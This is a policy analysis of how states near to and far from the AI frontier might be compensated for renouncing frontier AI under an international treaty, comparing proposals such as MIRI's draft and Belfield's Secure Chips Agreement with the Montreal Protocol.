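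Suppose, generously, that Norway could reach the frontier alone in ten years, at the end of 2036, and Kenya in 25, at the end of 2051. Under the worked example's short timelines, Norway would have a 10 per cent chance of finishing in time and Kenya well under 1 per cent. Under long timelines, the chances would be 75 per cent for Norway and 49 per cent for Kenya.

The cost rules out most of what remains. Leicht's estimate implies that a project starting now would cost $600 billion, and that a longer one would cost more. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds about $2 trillion, but its fiscal rule limits spending from the fund to about 3 per cent a year. That is about $60 billion a year, which a ten-year programme would use up entirely, and the money already helps to pay for hospitals and pensions. Kenya would have to find $24 billion a year for 25 years, nearly three quarters of its national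 budget.

If a programme takes 40 points, as Farland's does, Norway's option is worth nothing under short timelines and 35 points under long ones. But staying level with the leaders until AGI takes 2 points a year, which would use up all 35. So both governments seem able to promise never to build frontier AI and lose almost nothing except the small value of waiting to see whether timelines are long.

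### What a treaty could still take from them

That conclusion applies only to the chance to reach the frontier. A badly drafted treaty could also deprive a state far from the frontier of the chips it needs to run other people's models. A flat limit on the growth of computing power during a freeze would hurt countries that pose no threat.

An exemption for small buyers would solve most of this. At the rate assumed for Mistral's chips, a country needs more than 12,000 of them to reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months. Countries could buy freely if they stayed far enough below that number to leave a margin for longer training runs. Kenya would then lose nothing. Narvik's 100,000 chips could perform nearly eight times the threshold number of operations in three months, so Norway would have to let inspectors check that the chips were only running models.

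The exemption would also have to let countries share chips, since a pool for all of East Africa might exceed a limit meant for one country. Participants at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November proposed such regional pools to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Training below the frontier takes little enough compute that a treaty could permit it, at least for now. A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text, takes about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a thousandth of a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. That would be enough for a useful model in Norwegian or Swahili, and Norway's supercomputer could train it in about a week. But algorithms keep improving, so a treaty meant to stop dangerous models would have to lower its threshold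 over time. If negotiators cut the threshold to a third every year, it would fall to the level of this model in less than seven years. A state far from the frontier that expects AGI to be decades away should therefore care more about how the threshold will change than about where it starts.

Norway may also be able to join someone else's project. In March, Norway and Canada agreed to explore working together on frontier models, according to a joint statement published by the Norwegian government (2026). Karianne Tung, the Norwegian minister who signed the statement, said she wanted robust options in AI and large language models (Norwegian government, *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI*, 2026).

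With a median AGI arrival date of 2032, a joint project by the European Union, Canada and Australia was worth 26 points, or $780 billion. Norway would add about 2 per cent to the group's output, so its proportional share would be about $15 billion. If the project has a one-in-ten chance of going ahead, Norway gives up an expected $1.5 billion by signing a promise that covers joint projects. That is a small sum for Norway, but fifteen times the billion kroner for AI research. Nobody has proposed Kenya as a member, so this calculation does not apply to it.

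### Second-class membership

A treaty that let some states keep frontier AI and barred others from it would also lower the status of the states it barred. That loss would be no smaller for states far from the frontier, and it may matter more to a poor state than to a rich one.

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) explain why money might not make up for renouncing frontier AI. The countries of the Global Majority, which lie outside the rich world and hold most of its population, want control over AI and their own AI-based economies, whereas benefit-sharing may leave them dependent on whoever does the sharing. Wiaterek and Snoeij also object to the word "benefits", which they think hides the extraction behind the profits. Kenyans might agree, since many have labelled data for foreign AI developers for low pay.

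States far from the frontier have reason to doubt that AI's benefits will be shared, given how earlier promises to share turned out. Poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for medical research but usually haven't received the resulting pandemic products in exchange. Governments also declared that space exploration should benefit all humankind, yet most countries still play little part in it. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect a similar outcome for AI while the United States and China treat sharing as a way to compete, much like foreign aid.

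A state far from the frontier can want both control over its own AI and restraint at the frontier. According to Xinhua, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. These aims are compatible if "build" means building below the frontier.

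A treaty could reduce the loss of status by giving every state the same rule, such as a ban on training runs above a fixed size. The leaders would still own the best existing models, so the equality would be partly a formality, but Kenya would not have to sign a document that named it a lesser member. In the price formula, the loss of status (call it S) belongs outside the brackets with bargaining power, because a state suffers it whether or not its programme had any chance of success.

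### Would they end up on the periphery?

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that people in countries without frontier AI have more to fear from it than Americans do. American voters can make their government tax or restrain AI companies, and the companies' revenues add to the American tax base. Norwegians and Kenyans have neither protection. Their factories and service firms will have to compete with foreign rivals that use AI, whether or not they have good access to it themselves.

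Leicht expects that access to get worse. Developers worry about distillation, misuse and a shortage of computing power, and they can reduce all three problems by serving trusted American customers first. When Anthropic first released Mythos in April, no company or government outside the United States could use it. By late May a few American firms had a two-month head start. A delay like this matters most where AI systems compete directly, as in hacking or financial trading, because a system that was good enough last month may lose to a newer one.

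In this future Norway still grows richer, with better medicine and more leisure than today. But its exports buy a shrinking share of world output as other economies grow much faster, and it has little influence over world affairs. A government that cares about its citizens' living standards might accept that outcome, but one that cares about its relative power would not.

A far state could still reasonably renounce frontier AI. The harm Leicht describes comes from having poor access to AI or using it badly, and he doesn't think middle powers can catch up in a free market. He warns that trying would lead them to protect weak domestic developers, which would raise costs for every company that had to buy from those developers. Promising not to try could spare Norway that mistake. He argued the opposite in *The Moonshot*, but only for a large group of states with half a trillion dollars to spend.

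Kenya's position differs again because, as Leicht observes, lower-income countries usually have few strategic assets. This makes them less likely to waste those assets on a doomed national champion, but it also gives them less to bargain with if their access to foreign models gets worse. Both governments should resist any clause that restricts this access, since such a clause would hurt them far more than a ban on building their own models.

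### Who signed the September call

On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland launched a joint statement on frontier AI at the UN General Assembly (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Their leaders ask companies to submit to mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators. They ask governments to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another and make sure every region has the expertise to evaluate models. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

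The leaders did not ask anyone to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out. Their statement is not binding and leaves the thresholds undefined, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Signing it therefore required states to give up much less than any renunciation would.

Besides Norway and Finland, the first signatories were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Britain, France, India, Japan or South Korea, which Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* lists as other important AI players. DCNews' *22 de state susțin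 apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* also names Italy and Poland as non-signatories.

By one count, states nearer the frontier were more likely to sign. Of the eleven nearest, taken here as the United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Germany, Singapore and the Emirates, four signed (36 per cent). Of the other 182 UN members, 16 signed (9 per cent). The leaders and many of the strongest followers did not sign, but neither did most states far from the frontier.

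Neither pattern is good evidence about what states would ask for in a treaty. There are only twenty signatures, choosing a different eleven would change the percentages, and the list does not separate governments that refused from those that nobody asked. Six of the twenty are Nordic or Baltic states, which suggests the organisers' diplomatic ties mattered. France may have held back because it wanted to lead its own initiative, as ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested at the time.

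On 9 November President Macron of France launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which endorses the September statement among other efforts. The first states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, alongside companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations. Two weeks later Macron said 18 heads of state and government had signed, and argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

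The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the same passage in the Canadian version omits the word. One of the two may be an earlier draft. The difference matters for any treaty because states cannot rely on one another's restraint without some way to check it.

At the Barbados summit, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, had already criticised the September statement, arguing that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. He would rather see existing laws against hacking enforced and developers made liable, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. If AGI is only three years away,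 he is probably right that a new institution would come too late.

### A coalition without the superpowers

Some researchers want middle powers to go well beyond signing statements and form a binding agreement to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. The middle powers would not wait for either superpower to consent.

Members of the agreement would accept inspection of their own AI work and press other countries to do the same. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The agreement would define red lines for dangerous research in advance and set a penalty for crossing each one. Penalties would start with tighter export controls and could rise to sanctions and then complete economic isolation. All members would impose them together, so that no single country faced all the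 retaliation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's output and its population. Until then, no country would have to confront a superpower. After that, staying out would become more harmful as membership grew. Each superpower could also hurt the other badly by joining, and the proposers hope this would eventually make both prefer a halt.

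On rough 2025 figures, the twenty states that signed in September have about 15 per cent of the world's output but only 6 per cent of its people. Adding the rest of the European Union would raise those shares to about 25 and 9 per cent. To meet the population rule, the coalition would then still need India, or a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. The rule therefore gives populous states far from the frontier bargaining power unrelated to their ability to build AI.

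A country such as Kenya gives up almost nothing by promising not to build frontier AI, but it could give up a lot by joining a boycott. It would have to restrict its use of American and Chinese AI from the start, in the hope of stopping research later. A boycott would also bring Norway into conflict with Washington soon after it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips. The Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* presents membership as good for Norway's own security.

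The proposers accept that timing is critical. Diplomatic and economic pressure might work early on. Once a superpower believes that superintelligence is close, it may tolerate enormous losses to get there first. The coalition would then be left with threats of force, which few states could credibly make against a nuclear power. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, there is hardly time to recruit the members. The coalition would have plenty of time if AGI is decades away, but governments would have much less reason to make the sacrifice now.

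### When a state should want to sign for nothing

A state that expects to lose a race gains if nobody runs it. Let H be what a far state would gain if the leaders halted, and r the amount by which its signature raises the chance that they do. Its price of renunciation is then

the larger of zero and [P(A > L) × V + I − K], plus B + S − r × H

If r × H is larger than everything else, the price is negative and the state would be better off signing even without compensation.

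Suppose Farland would lose 30 points when AGI arrived in foreign hands. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, delaying that loss with a six-year halt would be worth about 6 points to Farland under short timelines and 3 under long ones. A halt that also made AGI safer would be worth more. If the halt required Farland's participation, Farland would gain about 6 points by renouncing frontier AI under short timelines, before counting status and bargaining power.

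A single far state rarely matters that much. If Farland's signature made the halt only 1 percentage point more likely, it would be worth 0.06 points, and even a slight loss of status would outweigh it. A hundred such states could together gain a great deal from a halt, while each had almost no reason to give anything up for one on its own. They could solve this problem by signing as a group, with each state's signature conditional on the others'.

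Some far states would lose from a halt to frontier AI. Norway's wealth fund owns shares in most of the large American technology companies. If a halt cut the fund's value by 5 per cent, Norway would lose $100 billion, far more than its share of any joint project. Kenya might lose new medicines or cheaper services that further progress would have brought, and waiting for them would be harder for Kenya than for Norway. H is positive only if a government thinks that the dangers of the race, including its own relative decline, outweigh such losses.

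Renouncing frontier AI can leave a latecomer state better off overall only if the leaders stop too. If Kenya and Norway renounce it while American and Chinese companies carry on, AGI arrives no later and neither state gains the benefit H. Both still lose whatever status and bargaining power they signed away. They could protect themselves by making a promise that takes effect only once inspectors confirm that the leaders have halted, and that lapses if the leaders start again.

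## Paying states according to their distance

An agreement to limit frontier AI would cover many more states than the two in the worked example. Suppose 5 states are as close to the frontier as Nearland, 100 are as far from it as Farland, and the leaders pay each state exactly what it gives up.

| | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 near states | 5 × 43 = 215 | 5 × 74 = 370 |
| 100 far states | 0 | 100 × 31 = 3,100 |
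| Total | 215 | 3,470 |
| Far states' share | 0% | 89% |

The total payment is sixteen times larger under long timelines than under short ones, and most of it goes to states that would get nothing under short timelines. Uncertainty about timelines helps the payers less than they might hope. If every government gives long timelines a 30 per cent chance, each far state wants about 9 points for giving up the option to wait and see. The total is then about 1,200 points, and more than three quarters of it still goes to far states.

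The figure of 3,470 is an upper bound because it assumes that 105 states could each win a prize of 100 points. At $30 billion a point, a value based on Leicht's costs for a joint project, those prizes would total $315 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output. If all the latecomers instead had to share a single prize of 100 points, only four near states could try for it under long timelines without expecting a loss. Each would expect to gain 3.6 points, so total compensation would be about 14 points.

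The leaders could pay that little only if the treaty would collapse when any state refused to sign. If it would go ahead anyway, a near state that stayed out alone would have the whole prize, so it would ask for 74 points, and a far state would ask for 31. Every state can make that argument, so the total returns to 3,470. Separate offers could break up a joint project cheaply because its members needed one another, but buying off rivals this way is expensive, since each would do better alone.

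The figure of 215 has the same flaw, though five states sharing a market is easier to imagine than 105 doing so. It also comes to about $6.5 trillion, roughly nine times what Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026. If latecomers had to pay to stay level with the leaders until AGI arrived, the bill under long timelines would fall to about 45, well below the roughly 190 due under short ones.

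### What the leaders could pay with

Leading states could compensate latecomers in forms other than cash. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the research centre GovAI, describes three things a leading state could share: the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. Leading states could also offer security guarantees and a say in decisions. Each of these five benefits makes up for a different loss.

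| What the state gives up | What could replace it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Income from frontier AI | Money, or a share of AI companies' profits | A later government can stop paying |
| Insurance against a cut-off | Chips, and a copy of a recent model, on the state's own soil | The chips may also be able to train models |
| Military advantage | A security guarantee | The guarantor may not keep its word |
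| Bargaining power | A vote on how the leaders develop and use AI | The leaders have to give up some control |

Clare, Manning and Dennis point out in their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that money is the most flexible payment, but does nothing for a government that wants a part in building AI. They mention a proposal for a bond that would buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends around the world. Ordinary access to models may be worth little as a payment, because companies already sell it in most countries. After the events of June 2026, a government might value a promise that nobody will take its access away more than the access itself.

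Whether compensation shares benefits or power also matters. Cheap access to a slightly older model makes the recipient richer but does not much change its position relative to the giver. A veto over how the giver uses its best system, or an unmonitored copy of that system, changes that position more. The two kinds of compensation overlap, since a large enough gift of money also makes a state more powerful. Benefits might satisfy a far state that gives up a small chance of success, but a near state that gives up 74 points would probably ask for some power as well.

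One reason to ask for power is that the giver can usually withdraw benefits. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use benefits to pressure the states that receive them. Suppose the leaders promise Nearland access worth 4 points a year for twenty years, 80 in total. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that they cut off access for good, the promise is worth only about 35. Under long timelines, Nearland should accept a promise worth 80 points but refuse one worth 35. A seat with a veto is harder to take back, though a leader that built AGI first might become strong enough to ignore any veto.

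### Why chips are an awkward payment

Chips suit many recipients best because they let a state run models at home, offer services to its own companies and depend less on foreign suppliers. But a state can also use chips to train models. Clare and colleagues note that sharing resources could help more countries develop their own AI. This would benefit the recipients, but it would undermine an agreement that pays them not to develop it.

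Suppose the leaders pay Farland in chips, which cut its catch-up time from twelve years to eight and the remaining cost of its programme from 40 to 30. Under long timelines, the value of its option rises from 31 points to 49, so Farland can ask for 18 points more when the deal comes up for renewal. Under short timelines, its option is still worth nothing, so chips are a much safer payment if AGI is close.

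Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests limiting how fast exported chips can exchange data, so that nobody could join them into the large clusters that frontier training needs. Exporters could then sell these chips to states they would not trust with ordinary ones. This works because training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025. A state could instead get time on chips in somebody else's data centre, but that brings back the risk that its access will be cut off.

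Chips also go out of date within a few years, so if a state leaves an agreement and its supply stops, it soon loses most of the advantage. Chipmaking machines, however, would keep producing chips long after the state had left.

### What two proposals offer other states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would bar member states from training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. For training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the site. They would also give up research that would bring superintelligence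 closer.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would require less. Members could still train frontier models if they followed safety and security standards set by an international agency. The countries that make advanced chips and the equipment to manufacture them would refuse to sell large quantities to any state that did not follow those standards.

| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
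| What members give up | All large training runs and some research | Frontier training outside the agreed standards |
| What members get | Chips for permitted uses, under monitoring | The most advanced chips in large quantities |
| What outsiders face | Presumed refusal of chips and chipmaking equipment, possible sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Refusal of the most advanced chips |
| Who controls the terms | The United States and China, each with a veto | The chip-producing states and the agency |

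Neither proposal sets terms by distance from the frontier. Scher and colleagues apply the same limits to every member. France would lose a business it already has, since training Mistral's Large 4 probably took about thirty times the limit. Kenya has nothing comparable to lose, though it would need American and Chinese approval to train even a useful Swahili model with 10 billion parameters. The draft does not compensate France for its larger loss or give members a right to use other countries' models, which remain under their owners' control.

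A few clauses could still lead to near and far states being treated differently. The United States and China may admit other states to the council that runs the agreement, and Scher and colleagues expect these to be states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. That would favour some near states, as well as the Netherlands, which makes machines essential to chipmaking. Members can normally sell each other chips, but sales of chipmaking equipment need the whole council's consent. That consent depends partly on the risk that the buyer will leave, and Scher and colleagues worry about a state that joins, builds up its own chip industry and then withdraws. Near states might therefore have more influence over the agreement than far ones but be allowed to buy less chipmaking equipment.

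Both proposals rely mainly on making it worse to stay outside. In the worked example, a near state's programme is worth starting only if its chance of a steady chip supply is at least about one in three under short timelines, or one in five under long ones. If suppliers refuse to sell to outsiders, even Nearland loses nothing further by signing, but it is still up to 74 points worse off than before the agreement existed. A government in that position may sign without payment and then look for a chance to leave. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a state that withdraws to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

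A threat to withhold chips also works only if every important supplier joins in. Belfield expected the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their chip imports. The threat is weaker against the Emirates now that G42 can import chips without a licence.

Belfield does propose tiers for a separate project, in which the United States and its allies would build frontier AI together with private companies. His model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, which had three tiers of partner. Partners in higher tiers paid more, received more technology and could buy the aircraft earlier. A similar arrangement for AI would reward allies that contribute money, engineers, energy or parts of the chip supply chain, and most of those allies are near states. Belfield argues that the United States has a reason to include them because they might otherwise build a rival project,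 though he doubts they could while some of them depend on American protection. A far state with little to contribute would probably get a low tier or none.

### States that exaggerate

If the leaders paid by distance, a far state would have good reason to claim it was near. In the worked example, Farland would gain 43 points by pretending to be Nearland, whether timelines are short or long.

Claims about hardware are the easiest to check. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find ones with about 10,000. Exaggeration is easier to catch than concealment, because a state that wants to be paid for its chips has to show them to inspectors. The inspectors would also need to find out who controls the chips, because they may belong to foreign companies, as most of those in Britain do.

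Ambition is harder to judge, because a government that announces a national programme may intend to carry it out or may want a larger payment for giving it up. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues noted that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were pursuing frontier AI and that those countries might eventually join the leaders. By the test that Schwab and colleagues applied eighteen months later, none of the three had a frontier developer.

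The leaders could protect themselves by paying for things a state can hand over. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips from their owners, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to monitored sites. An international version could pay each state for the chips it placed under inspection. Farland has few chips, so it could not collect much. The payments would still not cover much of what a near state gives up, including its engineers' prospects, and they would give states a reason to buy more chips before signing.

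### States that build up first

Paying states more the closer they are to the frontier gives them a reason to start the programmes that the payments are meant to stop. Suppose timelines are short and Nearland's government expects the leaders to make an offer in a year. If it starts its programme now and spends half of the 20 points, it will be one year from the frontier when the offer comes, with 10 points left to spend. Its compensation for renouncing will have risen from 43 to 69 points. After allowing for the chance that AGI arrives during that year, Nearland ends up about 11 points better off than if it had waited for the offer.

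Payments for stopping an activity may encourage more of it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a common refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories appear to have produced more of it to earn more credits. North Korea's reactor deal raised a similar worry, because it rewarded the country for stopping a programme it had promised never to start.

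The usual remedy is to sort states by their position on a past date, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. An AI treaty could use 30 July 2026, as Schwab and colleagues did, since outside estimates of each country's largest training runs already exist for that date. Chips bought later would not raise a state's payment, but they would still bring it closer to the frontier. If Nearland had kept building, it would be giving up 69 points and would refuse an offer of 43. A past date removes the reward for building up, but it works well only if negotiations are short or states agree not to expand during them.

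### When payer and recipient expect different dates

The leaders and the latecomers may also disagree about when AGI will arrive. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* argues that most middle powers underestimate how fast AI is improving. His main evidence is how they responded to an American export rule, since withdrawn, that sorted countries into three tiers by how many advanced chips they could buy. The rule put India in the middle tier and split the European Union's members between tiers. Leicht expected the affected countries to negotiate hard or at least protest, but he saw a serious response only from the Emirates, which persuaded the next administration to change course.

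The June 2026 cut-off has probably made governments more alert. If some of the gap remains, it would damage a deal in two ways. A government that expects AGI late asks for more, and it thinks it is getting less because it puts a low value on access to frontier models. Leicht makes only the second point. He thinks middle powers that do not know how much they need access will refuse to make large, lasting concessions for it.

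Suppose the United States has short timelines and offers Nearland model access that it thinks is worth 50 points. It thinks Nearland is giving up only 43, so the offer looks generous. If Nearland has long timelines, it may think it is giving up 74 points for access worth 20. The two governments could fail to agree even if both are honest. The disagreement with Farland is worse, because a payer with short timelines thinks Farland has no chance of catching up and sees no reason to pay anything, while Farland wants 31 points.

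The leaders could try to persuade latecomers that AGI is close, but they would obviously benefit from being believed, because they could then pay latecomers less. Leicht reports that visits from the heads of AI companies have made some European policymakers more sceptical, because they suspected a sales pitch. He thinks established American, and perhaps British, foreign-policy and security officials would be more convincing.

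A better solution is to make the total payment depend on when AGI arrives. Suppose the United States pays Nearland 2.15 points a year until then. Nearland, which has long timelines, expects about 35 years of payments totalling 74 points, which is exactly its price. The United States, which has short timelines, expects to pay for little more than four years and spend about 9 points. Each side thinks it has a good deal because it expects the other's timelines to be wrong. Discounting at 5 per cent a year narrows the gap but does not close it. Nearland would then need payments that it values at 66 points, and the United States would expect them to cost about 18.

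These payments would have to continue through any freeze. If the treaty delayed AGI by six years, the United States would expect to pay about 22 points instead of 9, still well below 43. The treaty would also need a test of when AGI had arrived that neither side could manipulate, which will be difficult while forecasters cannot agree on a definition. Nearland's income would stop when AGI arrived, which might be when it needed help most.

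The arrangement does not work if the recipient expects AGI sooner than the payer does. The natural bargain would then be a large payment after AGI arrives, but by that time the payer might be too powerful for anyone to hold it to its promise. With annual payments before AGI, Nearland at least keeps what it has already received if the leaders stop paying.

### Separate terms under the Montreal Protocol

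The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how a treaty can sort states by a measured quantity. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. From the early 1990s, a fund financed by richer countries covered their extra cost of switching to substitutes. Members could not trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

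MIRI's draft has an equivalent of the ozone treaty's trade ban but not of its fund. Seven developing and seven developed countries sat on the committee that ran the fund, and major decisions needed a majority of each group. States far from the frontier might value a similar say over an AI fund, especially if the United States and China kept their vetoes over everything else.

The ozone treaty also gave developing countries a reason to use more ozone-depleting chemicals at first, because it based their later limits on how much they used between 1995 and 1997. But it capped that baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person, so a country could not gain by using more than that. An AI treaty could likewise cap how many chips count towards a state's payment.

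An AI treaty should limit the total number of chips a state controls rather than the number per person, because the size of a training run depends on how many chips one developer can bring together, whatever the country's population. India could have few chips per person and still have enough for a frontier programme. The ozone negotiators faced a similar problem with China and India, which were both below the per-person threshold but large enough to undo much of what other countries achieved. Donors therefore promised to raise the fund's first budget from $160 million to $240 million if both joined.

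The fund also had an easier job, because a factory could show what its new equipment cost, while a government has no invoice for what it lost by giving up a chance at frontier AI. With a hundred far states, the leaders would probably have to use a simple formula anyway, such as a fixed allowance of chips and money adjusted for population and income. With only five near states, they could negotiate with each government separately.
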